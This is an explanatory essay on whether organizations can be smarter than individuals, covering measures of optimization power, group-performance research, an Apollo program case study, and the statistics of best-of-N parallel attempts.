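# Can an organization be smarter than any one person? What parallel work and accumulated results add to individual minds, and where the gain stops

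## What does it mean for an organization to be smarter than a person?

An aircraft manufacturer designs better airliners than any one of its engineers could design alone. But a large company that took up the board game Go would probably play only about as well as its strongest player.

Both cases come from Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment. An organization here is a set of people with some arrangement for dividing work, sharing results and making decisions, so the term covers a trivia team as well as a space agency. Psychologists have compared groups with single people for about a century. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys research going back to a 1924 experiment in which Gordon compared individual guesses of an object's weight with the average guess of a group. People who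 study the risks of advanced AI took up the question later, because if companies already think better than any human, people have some experience of living with things smarter than they are. Judging whether an organization is smarter than a person requires some measure of how well each has done, and a decision about which person to compare it with.

### Counting the outcomes that would have been as good

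The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that applies equally to a person, a company or natural selection. It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst, and some way of counting them. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one that came about, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take the logarithm:

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

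The score, in bits, is −log₂ of the share of options that are at least as good as the one chosen. If a committee picks the second best of eight possible warehouse sites, two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best site would have scored 3 bits, and the worst would have scored 0, since every site is at least as good as the worst one. Each additional bit halves the share, so at 20 bits only about one option in a million is at least as good as the one chosen.

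Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) uses a Toyota Corolla as its example of a large score. Almost none of the ways to arrange its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would make a car, and even shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner nearly always makes the car worse. The Corolla can score highly without being the best possible car or the work of one person. When a reader pointed out that a car maker owes much of the result to the surrounding society, Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason to speak of optimization processes and not just of optimizers, since a nuclear power plant takes "an economy and a history of science".

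Counting outcomes is misleading when some are much more likely than others. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, therefore replaces the count with the probability that a result at least this good would have happened if nobody had acted. Two bits then means that this probability was one in four.

Bits also add up across independent tasks. If a firm picks the second best of eight sites in each of ten towns, the default chance of doing at least that well in every town is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million, so the firm gets 20 bits. A person who finds the one-in-a-million answer to a single very hard problem also gets 20 bits, though most people would hesitate to call the two equally smart.

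### What the number leaves out

The formula has no term for effort. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that it leaves out the number of trials and how many of them had to happen one after another. Another commenter, on *Optimization*, concluded that if effort doesn't count, the best method is usually exhaustive search, which means trying everything.

Readers of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) disagreed about whether its metric is well defined. A critic objected that an exhaustive search gets one score if it runs for ten minutes and another if it runs for ten years. A defender replied that the score belongs to a whole system, including its code, its hardware and the power available to it, and that a system that runs out of time before it finds anything scores zero. This answer seems right for organizations, because we want to measure a company together with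 its staff, budget and deadlines. But a company and a person are then systems of very different size, and the score alone doesn't show that difference.

Measures of optimisation based on the space of outcomes can also fail to reflect how hard an outcome is to achieve. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two equally accessible buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Their scores differ enormously, even though both are equally easy to press. Getting a taco is also much easier in Berkeley than in a desert. Adjusting the default probabilities can allow for this, but the commenter argues that finding the right defaults is more or less the whole problem. A reader of *How to measure optimisation power* makes a similar point with two problems, one asking for the missing number in a sum and the other for values that make a logical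 formula true. They can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, although any calculator can do the first and the second is a standard hard problem in computer science.

A ranking also doesn't record how much better one outcome is than another, so a solution could be thousands of bits harder to find than the ordinary one and barely more useful. The obvious fix is to give every outcome a value and measure upwards from the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries this and finds that adding a catastrophe to the list can push the score towards zero, even if the catastrophe was never going to happen. The post doesn't find a fix that works.

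How one draws the space of possible outcomes matters less than it seems to when comparing a group with a person. If both attempt the same task and their outcomes are ranked the same way, whichever reaches the better outcome scores at least as high as the other, however the space is drawn. Redrawing it changes only the size of the difference. We can therefore say that a company did better than its founder, but it would be unwise to rely on a claim that it is forty bits smarter. Yudkowsky concedes that exact figures are out of reach for the vast majority of real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal to approximate. The measure also leaves out the resources used, which is a more serious problem because organizations nearly always use more than individuals do.

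### Why Yudkowsky does not equate bits with intelligence

The economist Robin Hanson raised a version of the cost objection in a comment on the original post. He noted that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, and asked what distinguishes them from intelligence. Another reader suggested that wealth lets people outsource intelligence, as when someone buys a phone designed by clever engineers instead of designing one. Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant raw bits in a single domain to count as intelligence.

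Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives a fuller definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, had optimization power because it could steer a chessboard towards positions in which it won, but it had that power only in chess. The definition also requires breadth across domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, whereas a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection has breadth too, but human engineers are faster and need less computation, so the definition includes efficiency. As a rough measure, *Optimization* divides optimization power by the resources used.

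A large company has plenty of optimization power and usually works across more domains than any of its employees, but this definition can still rate it as less intelligent than one person. Suppose a firm of ten thousand people takes a year to do something that one good engineer could have done in the same year. The firm achieves the same bits of optimization with ten thousand times the labor, so on that task it is much less intelligent than the engineer. Dividing by resources keeps headcount alone from counting as intelligence, but it is crude. Blind search needs about twice as many tries for each additional bit, so bits per person fall as a searching team grows, even if everyone works efficiently. The comparison also fails in the cases that make organizations interesting, where no single person could reach the result with any amount of resources, because there is then no individual resource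 figure to divide by.

### Smarter than whom?

In a 1982 review of experiments on groups and individuals, Gayle Hill found that researchers compared groups with an individual, the most competent individual in a collection of people, those people's pooled answers, or a mathematical model of performance. A slightly different list of comparisons is useful for organizations: the average member, the best member, the best human anywhere, and one person given as many hours as the whole group spent.

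Whether a group is smarter than a person depends on which person it is compared with, as an invented example shows. Four people work alone on ten puzzles and solve 3, 5, 6 and 8 of them. Then they work together on ten similar puzzles and solve 7. The group is smarter than its average member, who solved 5.5, but not as smart as its best member, who solved 8. A champion from outside the group might have solved all ten. If the four worked together for an hour, the fair comparison may be with one person given four hours, who might solve nine or might spend the extra time stuck on one puzzle.

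*Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared four-person groups with four people working independently on problems that required them to work out a hidden rule. The groups found correct hypotheses about as often as the second-best of the four individuals. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether groups are compared with a typical person or with the best one. The groups did match the best individual at avoiding implausible hypotheses. Groups sometimes meet the stricter standard in full. Scientific American's *Better Than Individuals* describes a University of Illinois study of 760 students working on letter and word problems, in which groups of three, four and five outperformed even the brightest of the same number of people working separately. Pairs did no better than two people working apart.

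For most purposes, comparing an organization with its best member is more informative than comparing it with its average member. An organization that knows who its ablest member is could give the job to that person alone. Beating the average member shows only that the group did better than a randomly chosen member would on average.

Comparing an organization with the best human anywhere is an even harsher test, and it partly measures recruitment, since a company may not employ the world champion. The equal-hours standard separates the effect of organizing people from the effect of having more labor. A thousand people working for one year put in a thousand working years, or twenty-five careers of forty years each. No one can work that long, so for large firms the standard is a thought experiment. *Superintelligence 5* (2014), part of an online reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's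 book *Superintelligence*, considers a version with a single mind sped up to match the group. The fast mind doesn't have to split the task or explain anything to colleagues, so it should do at least as well at anything the group can do. The guide notes that groups may still have an advantage because they often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but adds that a fast mind could partly make up for this by trying different approaches at different times.

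### Four ways of being better

According to the same guide, a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. For organizations, four dimensions are useful.

Throughput is how much work gets done per unit of time. In AI Impacts' example, ten therapists see ten times as many patients as one, but no patient gets better therapy as a result. Breadth is how many fields the work covers. A hospital can carry out many more kinds of procedure than any one person who works there. Latency is how long one piece of thinking takes. A company can't write an operating system in one minute, however many programmers it has. Depth is how hard a single idea can be. Ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have come up with general relativity, as Einstein did. These last two examples come from the introductory site AISafety.info, and the one about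 physicists is a conjecture, much less certain than the one about programmers.

People tend to confuse throughput with latency. If one person takes ten minutes to find a fact on the internet, the same person working ten times as fast takes one minute. Ten ordinary people searching side by side will be only a little quicker than one, depending on how much their luck and skill vary. Organizations can also look faster than they are. When someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react at once, but only at the speed of one person. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that the company may have worked out its procedures and incentives for dealing with theft over months or years beforehand.

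Bostrom's book defines superintelligence as a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and divides it into three forms that match these dimensions fairly well. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, so its advantages are in latency and throughput. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and adding more of them or organizing them better improves it. Its strengths are throughput and breadth. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* summarizes Bostrom's third form as at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", which is an advantage in depth. Bostrom adds that each form could eventually produce the other two, so they differ only in what they can do directly. Existing companies come closest to the collective form, though Bostrom reserves the name for systems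 far more powerful than any present group.

### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

How much extra people help depends on the job. Addressing five hundred wedding invitations is a divisible task, which means people can split it into parts, do them separately and then combine the results. Five friends will finish in about a fifth of the time one would take. A treasure hunt is a serial task, in which each step needs the result of the one before, because each clue leads to the location of the next. Five friends may solve each clue a little sooner than one would, but none of them can go ahead to the sixth clue while the others are still working on the fourth.

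*Group Problem Solving*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Oregon, makes a similar distinction between divisible tasks and unitary ones, which can't be subdivided. It also sorts tasks by how the members' contributions combine. In a tug-of-war, the efforts add up. On a night watch, one person's alertness can make up for another's drowsiness. With a mathematical problem, one member's solution can serve as the whole group's. A relay race needs a separate contribution from every runner, but it is still serial, because the second runner can't set off until the first arrives. To be divisible in the useful sense, a task needs parts that people can work on without waiting for each other. The wing and cabin teams on an airliner can work this way for months at a time, but two people choosing the next move in a game of Go mostly can't.

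## How did the Apollo program do what no engineer could do alone?

Apollo was the American program that landed astronauts on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972. When President Kennedy asked Congress on 25 May 1961 to commit the country to a landing before the decade ended, American astronauts had made one flight, which lasted fifteen minutes and didn't reach orbit. *Managing the Moon Program* (Logsdon, Tindall and colleagues, 1999) records the recollection of Robert Gilruth, who led NASA's work on crewed spacecraft, that he told Kennedy before the speech that a landing might be possible but that he wasn't sure. The first landing came on 20 July 1969, a little over eight years after the speech.

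*The Secret of Apollo*, Johnson's history of how space projects came to manage complexity, reports that the program "purportedly" involved 300,000 people at 20,000 contractors and 200 universities in 80 countries. Fox Business' *The Apollo 11 Moon landing cost billions of dollars* (2019) gives 400,000 people, so a few hundred thousand is the safest estimate. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* puts the cost at $25.8 billion at the time, or $263.8 billion in 2019 dollars. Of the original sum, $9.4 billion went to rockets and $8.1 billion to spacecraft.

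No individual could have supplied the labor Apollo required. But labor alone doesn't explain why the program succeeded, since other large and expensive rocket projects have failed.

### Choosing the route

NASA couldn't divide up the work until it knew what to build, which depended on the route to the Moon. *Enchanted Rendezvous* (Hansen, 1995) describes the three routes that NASA's leaders discussed in January 1961. Under direct ascent, a rocket roughly the size of a battleship would send a spacecraft straight to the Moon's surface, and the same spacecraft would fly home. Under Earth-orbit rendezvous, two smaller rockets would launch the pieces of a spacecraft, which would join up in Earth orbit, then travel to the Moon and land whole. Under lunar-orbit rendezvous, a mother ship would wait in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down, and only the top half of the lander would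 return to it.

Lunar-orbit rendezvous saves weight because the heat shield and the fuel for the trip home stay in lunar orbit, so the lander doesn't burn fuel carrying them down to the surface and back up. William Michael, an engineer at NASA's Langley center in Virginia, calculated in early 1960 that parking in lunar orbit could save half the mission's weight or more. The arithmetic wasn't hard. On the morning Michael first showed his figures to colleagues, a team from the Vought company arrived at Langley and presented much the same idea. A Russian had described the basic principle in 1916, and a Briton had in 1948.

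John Houbolt, a Langley engineer who specialized in rendezvous, took up the idea in 1960 and argued for it for two years. That December he told NASA's leaders that it would cut the weight they had to launch by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Max Faget, one of NASA's leading spacecraft designers, jumped up and said, "His figures lie." Faget was rude, but there were serious objections to the idea. A ship in two parts needs a second cabin, more guidance equipment and more electrical power, which might use up the weight saved. A crew that missed its rendezvous near the Moon would also be beyond rescue, whereas a crew in Earth orbit could come down. Houbolt replied that the weight estimates for the rival plans would grow too, that those plans offered no rescue from the Moon either, and that an attached lander could serve as a lifeboat, as it did for the crew of Apollo 13 in 1970.

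For most of 1961, John Houbolt failed to persuade NASA's committees to adopt lunar-orbit rendezvous. George Low, who chaired a committee on lunar landings, dropped the idea on the advice of a single member and later called this his own mistake. Another committee ranked it a distant third, with no first-place votes. Houbolt sat on the next one, whose chairman refused to discuss the idea because it wasn't in the committee's charter. In November 1961, Houbolt bypassed several layers of management and sent a nine-page letter to Robert Seamans, NASA's second-ranking official, in which he asked, "Do we want to go to the moon or not?"

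Seamans had the case looked at again. Joseph Shea, an engineer who had just joined NASA and had no strong preference, visited Langley and was persuaded that the idea deserved a detailed study. Meanwhile Faget's group was looking for a way to land the whole command ship that let the pilots see the ground. It considered a porch outside and a glass bubble on top before giving up. Wernher von Braun, whose rocket center had favored Earth-orbit rendezvous, changed sides in June 1962, against the wishes of most of his staff. NASA announced the choice on 11 July.

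The participants never agreed on how much Houbolt mattered. Gilruth thought NASA would have reached the same decision without him, while Seamans and Low remembered Gilruth's group changing its mind only after the letter. Houbolt's division chief guessed that the decision would have taken several more years without him. That seems the most plausible view, since the difficulty of landing a large ship would eventually have pushed engineers towards a small lander. But NASA's deadline was the end of 1969, so it didn't have several years to spare.

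### Parts and the joints between them

The choice of route also settled where one team's work would end and another's begin. Hansen notes that a single ship that did everything would have been a compromise between its different jobs. NASA could now design each module for one job. North American Rockwell in California built the command module, which carried the crew and brought them home, and the service module, which held most of the supplies and the main engine. Grumman in New York built the lunar module. Because it would fly only in a vacuum, its designers could ignore streamlining and give it spindly legs and paper-thin walls.

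In *The Spaceships*, Low counts 4 million parts, 40 miles of wire and 100,000 drawings, divided among 26 subsystems, each a set of equipment that does one job, such as supplying oxygen or electricity. The engineers who designed the life-support unit had to know how to remove carbon dioxide from exhaled air, but not how to navigate by the stars, because a laboratory at MIT was working on that. This kind of specialization gives an organization its breadth, because each field takes years to learn and different people can learn different fields at the same time.

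Some of the specialists had to create their own specialty. When Michael and his colleagues turned to space travel in 1957, they taught themselves the mathematics of orbits from a 1914 book, the only helpful one in Langley's technical library.

Dividing a machine creates interfaces, the boundaries where one group's hardware has to work with another's. In *What Made Apollo a Success?*, Low's rule is to keep the connections between complex pieces of hardware as few as possible. Only about 100 wires ran between the Saturn rocket and the Apollo spacecraft, so one person could understand all of them and work out what a change on either side would do. Low guessed that ten times as many wires would have required a hundred or even a thousand times as many people. The hundredfold figure fits a simple count of pairs. If any two wires can affect each other, 100 wires make 4,950 pairs to check and 1,000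 wires make 499,500, about a hundred times as many.

Engineers went to some trouble to avoid awkward interfaces. Before NASA settled on the small lander, Faget's group might have had to share a steerable landing rocket with a NASA center in Cleveland, and its controls would have run through both groups' hardware. Faget's group proposed that Cleveland instead build a cruder rocket that would fall away a thousand feet above the Moon. His group would build a small landing stage for the rest of the descent, so it would control both sides of the delicate connection.

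Some problems involve several parts of a rocket at once. The engine shakes the whole vehicle, breaking structural joints and electrical connections far from the engine, and Johnson explains that no structural, propulsion or electrical engineer could fix this alone. Systems engineering is the work of making the parts function together properly. Committees with members from each organization worked out the interfaces, and engineers recorded them in formal documents.

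George Mueller took charge of crewed flight at NASA headquarters in 1963. According to Cummings (2017), in *The unrecognised simplicities of effective action #2*, he also set up the same five offices at headquarters and at each center, covering program control, systems engineering, testing, reliability and flight operations. A test engineer in Texas could then talk every day to the test engineers in Washington without going through the director of the Texas center.

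### The fire and the control of changes

Much of this method came from the Air Force, which had developed it because its missiles kept exploding. In the 1950s, the Air Force saved time by designing, testing and manufacturing its first long-range missiles at the same time. Johnson describes engineers agreeing on design changes in meetings and visits, often with no contractual record. The Atlas missile then failed alarmingly often. Cummings quotes a participant who called the results "random success", because nobody had a record of how they had made a good missile and could repeat it.

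The remedy was configuration management. Engineers keep an exact description of the current design, and nobody changes anything that affects other people's work until a manager has approved the change and told everyone concerned. Lichtgarn's review of Johnson's book *The Secret of Apollo* describes how Mueller brought dozens of Air Force managers into NASA under General Samuel Phillips and imposed the system there.

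The system wasn't yet working well enough on 27 January 1967. Three astronauts were in an Apollo command module filled with pure oxygen, doing a routine test on the launch pad, when a spark, perhaps from a short circuit, started a fire that killed them within seconds. NASA gave Low the job of rebuilding the spacecraft, and he later listed three mistakes. The first was the use of pure oxygen on the pad, where everyone had overlooked the danger. In space the cabin would hold the oxygen at about a third of normal air pressure, and things would burn much as they do in ordinary air, but on the pad the pressure was three times higher and most nonmetallic materials burned explosively.

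The second mistake was the amount of flammable material in the cabin. Some of it came from an earlier fix. After moisture shorted out equipment on a Mercury flight, Apollo's engineers coated the electrical connections with an insulator that kept water out very well but, as they later discovered, burned in oxygen. The third mistake was controlling changes so poorly that investigators couldn't establish exactly what had been inside the spacecraft at the time of the fire.

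Low's answer was a change board that met every Friday at noon and often continued well into the night. Its members included NASA's chief spacecraft engineer, the heads of flight operations and of the astronauts, a doctor, a scientist, and the program managers from North American and Grumman. After they argued, Low decided, usually on the spot and in front of the people who liked the decision least. He assumed that every change was undesirable because it made all tests of the old design worthless. The board considered even a change to a small piece of plastic inside an astronaut's ballpoint pen. In 90 meetings between June 1967 and July 1969, it considered 1,697 changes, about nineteen a meeting, and approved 1,341.

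The redesign shows why the board needed so many kinds of people. Engineers replaced the inward-opening hatch, which had helped trap the crew, with a heavier one that opened outwards. They added an outer layer of glass cloth to the pressure suits, but it shed particles that made the astronauts itch, so they had to invent a coating for it. They could not make the cabin fireproof in pure oxygen at launch pressure. Faget suggested filling it with 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen for launch and changing to pure oxygen in orbit. The mixture had to satisfy doctors as well as engineers, because it needed enough nitrogen to reduce the fire risk but not so much that the crew would get the bends. The first crew flew 21 months after the fire.

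### Testing on the ground and in flight

Low considered testing the most important single reason for the spacecraft's reliability. Before installing a component, engineers shook it and heated and cooled it to expose bad workmanship. Of the components otherwise ready to install, 5 percent failed the vibration tests and 10.3 percent failed the thermal tests. Some of these might not have failed in flight, but even a low fault rate matters when a spacecraft has many components. If each of 100 components independently has a 5 percent chance of a hidden fault, the chance that none of them has one is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

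Flight tests came next, and Low wanted each one to add as much new experience as people and equipment could absorb.

| Flight | Date | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 4 | November 1967 | First Saturn V rocket; heat shield tested at the speed of a return from the Moon |
| Apollo 5 | January 1968 | Lunar module in Earth orbit, without a crew |
| Apollo 6 | April 1968 | Repeat of Apollo 4, with serious failures in the rocket |
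| Apollo 7 | October 1968 | First crew, in the command and service module |
| Apollo 8 | December 1968 | Crew in lunar orbit, without a lander |
| Apollo 9 | March 1969 | Both spacecraft together, with rendezvous and docking in Earth orbit |
| Apollo 10 | May 1969 | Rehearsal around the Moon of everything short of landing |
| Apollo 11 | July 1969 | Landing |

The first entry resulted from a decision by Mueller. NASA had planned to prove each stage of the rocket before testing the next. As Cummings recounts, Mueller replaced this plan with "all-up" testing, in which the first flight uses every stage live, in a form as close as possible to the one that will go to the Moon. A complete rocket can fail in more ways. If three stages each work nine times in ten, all three work together only 73 percent of the time. But a successful flight tests everything at once, including the joints between stages,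 and saves the rockets and months that partial flights would have used. The third Saturn V to fly took the crew of Apollo 8 to the Moon, thirteen months after the first flew.

Even with all-up testing, NASA needed to repeat flights. Apollo 4 went almost perfectly, and defects in the propulsion system and in the section joining the spacecraft to the rocket became apparent only when NASA repeated the flight as Apollo 6. Engineers then ran a large program of ground tests before the Saturn V flew again.

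The flights had to be flown in sequence, because the plan for each depended on what happened on the one before, but the work between flights could be divided among many people. Engineers usually had about six weeks to deal with the anomalies from one flight before the next. Apollo 10 returned with 38 recorded anomalies across its two spacecraft, and all of them had to be dealt with before Apollo 11. One person clearing one problem a week would have needed most of a year. In one case, the temperature in a fuel cell, which supplied electricity, had begun to swing up and down. Engineers from NASA, North American and the fuel cell's manufacturer analyzed its stability, ran a full test, and showed that the swings would stay within limits. Low thought the same question might have taken a year or more as a research project.

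### Two rockets that failed

On 3 July 1969, less than three weeks before the Moon landing, a European rocket called Europa failed for the fourth time in a row. Johnson uses this failure to show what happens without integration. Britain supplied the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third, while other countries built the test satellite and the ground equipment. The joint organization in charge couldn't award contracts or direct the engineering, and its member governments kept technical data from one another. When German and Italian engineers first tried to connect their parts, the rings had different diameters. The British stage worked well when tested alone, but every flight that involved more than one stage failed, and all but one of those failures came from an interface.

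European governments eventually replaced the organization with the European Space Agency, which borrowed heavily from NASA's methods and succeeded. This is fairly good evidence that management mattered, because both efforts involved many of the same countries and industries. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the new agency also had more authority and could learn from the earlier failures.

The Soviet Union is a harder test, because it had launched the first satellite and put the first person into orbit. Its Moon rocket, the N1, was about as large as the Saturn V. It flew four times between 1969 and 1972, and every flight failed before the first stage finished its burn. To save the time and money needed to build a large enough test stand, Soviet engineers never fired the complete stage on the ground, so its thirty engines first ran together at the first launch. The N1 therefore had all-up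 flight tests without the ground tests that made them a reasonable risk for NASA.

The failure has other explanations. The Soviet leadership committed to a landing only in 1964, three years after Kennedy, and spent less on it. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, died in 1966. He had quarreled over fuels with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, so a bureau that mainly made aircraft engines built the N1's engines. Another bureau pursued its own lunar project. These explanations are hard to separate from poor integration, since lack of money and time helps explain the missing test stand, and bureaus that won't work together are themselves an integration problem. The N1's failure shows that talent and experience weren't enough, but it can't show that better testing alone would have saved the rocket.

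### Could NASA do it again?

Cummings argues that NASA lost its institutional memory after 1969, as budgets fell. He reports Mueller's partial explanation that the methods had come from outside NASA and never became established there. Cummings's most striking example is a $125 million Mars probe that crashed because one team was using imperial units and another metric ones, a mismatch that an interface document is meant to prevent.

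By March 2026, Artemis, NASA's current program to return astronauts to the Moon, had not yet shown that the capability survived. Dreier (2026) wrote that month in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that Apollo was still the only successful program of human lunar landings. Dreier dates Artemis from a 2017 presidential directive, so it had already been running for about as long as Apollo took from Kennedy's speech to the first landing.

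But Artemis's smaller budget makes the comparison unfair. Apollo cost about $290 billion up to its first landing, in 2025 dollars, while Dreier's projection for Artemis is roughly $105 billion, a little over a third as much. A program with that budget might well have been slow even if every Apollo engineer had still been at work. Still, having landed people on the Moon once did not leave NASA able to do it again on demand. It needed a new program, with new money and years of preparation.

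### Breadth and throughput

Low wrote that the Wright brothers could design and build an entire airplane, including its engine, but that with Apollo "no single person can keep all of its details in his head". Yet he also wrote that by July 1969 he had come to understand both spacecraft. Both can be true if understanding a machine means knowing what each part does, how it connects to the others and whom to ask about the rest. Every part had someone who understood it in detail, and a few people understood how the parts fitted together.

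Apollo's advantage over an individual was therefore mainly in breadth and throughput, and much less in depth. The plan's most important idea rested on calculations that several people had made independently, and the hard part was getting colleagues to take them seriously. The organization was also no quicker than a person when a decision had to come within seconds. As Apollo 11 descended, its overloaded computer set off alarms, and flight controller Steve Bales judged that it was safe to go on. Neil Armstrong landed with about twenty seconds of fuel left. Thousands of hours of simulation and planning had prepared both men, but the program could not divide those decisions among its 300,000 people.

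## How much is gained by making many attempts in parallel?

NASA couldn't divide the choice of a route to the Moon among its teams, as it later divided the spacecraft, because half a route is useless. But several groups could each work out a whole route, and NASA could take the best one. An organization can handle many indivisible tasks this way, by having people attempt the whole task separately and keeping the best result. This is usually called best-of-N, where N is the number of attempts. It is wasteful because nearly all the work is discarded.

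### The best of N ideas

Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two ideas in three score between 80 and 120. If two people each suggest an idea, their scores differ by about 22.6 points on average. The better idea scores half that difference above the pair's average, which is itself 100 on average, so the better idea averages a little over 111.

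For larger groups, start with the chance that every idea falls below some score x. If a single idea falls below x with probability F(x), and the ideas are independent, then all N of them do so with probability F(x)ᴺ. This gives the whole distribution of the best idea, and for a normal curve its average is

expected best = mean + standard deviation × e(N)

where e(N) depends only on the number of attempts.

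| Attempts (N) | e(N) | Expected best | Gain in bits (about log₂ N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 111 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 131 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 150 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 165 | 10 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 | 228 | 33 |

The first thousand people raise the expected best score by 65 points, and the rest of the world's population adds only about 63 more. Each 20-point rise in the standard cuts the share of ideas that meet it by a larger factor. One idea in 44 scores above 140, one in about 740 above 160, and one in about 32,000 above 180. For large N, e(N) grows very slowly, roughly as the square root of 2 ln N.

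The last column uses Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power, with one person's ideas as the default. The best of N ideas typically falls in about the top 1/N of everything one person might suggest, so its score is about log₂ N bits. As N grows, the bits keep rising while the points level off, because bits measure only how rare an idea is.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, simulated this model a hundred million times and also found diminishing returns. He stated a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, but the results he quoted were about 107 for two people, 125 for a hundred and 135 for a thousand. Those results fit a standard deviation of about 10 to 12; with 20, they should be 111, 150 and 165. Returns still diminish with the corrected figures, since the best idea from a thousand people is only 65 percent better than one person's average.

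Miles also called the team of a thousand clearly superintelligent, because even its worst results would be rare for an individual. The corrected figures support the point about rarity. On a one-in-a-hundred bad day, the team's best idea still scores about 152, which one person manages about once in two hundred tries. But every idea the team has is one that a human could have had. A single person whose typical ideas scored 165 would do as well as the whole team.

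### When a few ideas are worth far more than the rest

The value of inventions has a fatter tail than a normal curve. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations account for between 48 and 93 percent of all profits, depending on the sample. The distribution is roughly log-normal, meaning the logarithm of the profit follows a normal curve.

Scherer modeled research as throwing darts blindly at a board with 100 cells, each holding a payoff. The typical payoff was about $1,000, and each standard deviation of luck multiplied it by ten. Over 40 boards, the largest payoff averaged $334,532, almost half the total on an average board. The best of 100 attempts is worth about 300 times a typical one here, compared with one and a half times on the normal curve. Scherer's thrower kept every new payoff, not only the best, but so much of the money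 lay in one cell that this made little difference. At $4,000 a throw, someone with perfect aim would have stopped after 29 throws on average, while the blind thrower did best by making at least 100.

Some distributions have even heavier tails. If doubling the value an idea must reach always leaves a quarter as many ideas that qualify, the value of the best idea grows with the square root of the number of attempts, so a hundred times as many attempts make the best one ten times as valuable. A drug company might therefore be right to screen thousands of molecules, while a firm choosing a slogan for its vans could reasonably stop at ten.

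### Attempts that resemble each other

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. But people who went to the same schools and read the same journals tend to have the same good ideas and make the same mistakes. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's scores on the same problem. Part of each score is common to everyone. That part raises or lowers all the ideas together, so choosing among them gains nothing from it. The part that varies between people has a standard deviation √(1 − ρ) times the original, so the gain is multiplied by the same factor.

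At a correlation of 0.75, the gain is half as large. The expected best from a thousand people falls from 165 to 132, which is about what a dozen independent people would produce. Hiring another thousand similar people would hardly help, but finding a dozen who think differently might.

*Parallel Experimentation and Evolutionary Analogies* (Ellerman, 2003) recommends that research teams share their successes but stay separate enough to keep their attempts different. Ellerman takes the idea from the biologist Sewall Wright, who noticed that animal breeders split a herd into small, partly separate groups that drift in different directions. When one group produces a clearly superior animal, the breeder crosses it into the others, but not too often, because constant crossing would make all the groups alike. How much contact research teams should have remains a matter of judgment.

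### Who can tell which idea is best?

Someone also has to pick the winner. Suppose a manager gives each idea a score, and let r be the correlation between the manager's scores and the true quality of the ideas on offer. The idea with the highest score is then partly good and partly lucky in its judge, and the gain shrinks by a factor of r. With both corrections, the formula becomes

expected quality of the chosen idea = mean + r × √(1 − ρ) × standard deviation × e(N)

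If r and ρ are both 0.5, the idea chosen from a thousand people's attempts is worth about 123. Five independent people with a perfect judge would do equally well.

Even this may be too generous, because it assumes that the judge is equally reliable at every level of quality. A judge might rank ordinary ideas well and the best ones badly. A group can use only the good ideas that its deciders recognize as good, which is called the recognition limit. Miles illustrates it with move 37 by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, in a game from its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. One commentator thought the move was a mistake, but it more or less won the game. If one strong player in ten thousand would have thought of it, a company employing a hundred thousand such players would hear it suggested about ten times. Its best players would reject it each time, because they had learned that such moves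 are bad.

NASA's committees had nearly done the same with lunar-orbit rendezvous, and more engineers with the same idea would not have solved that problem.

Organizations can often get around the recognition limit by testing. Thomas Edison reportedly tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp, and anyone could see whether a lamp was still glowing. A good test brings r close to 1, but tests cost money. Miles points out that a rocket's explosion is conclusive but expensive evidence of a bad design, and that spotting the fault on the blueprint takes much the same skill as designing a rocket that works.

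### Paying for several prototypes

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the RAND Corporation's research on Air Force policy, the American economist Richard Nelson (1959) recommends running competing projects through the early, cheap stages of development. The case for this is strongest when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system.

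In an example Scherer takes from Nelson's 1961 article, the Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, after which tests show whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 40 percent chance of being good. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and finish a good one if there is one. Nelson assumed that each month of delay cost $1 million.

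| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

Building two prototypes is quicker and cheaper than building one, because having a second often means the Air Force can avoid finishing a poor design. When delay is also taken into account, three prototypes are best.

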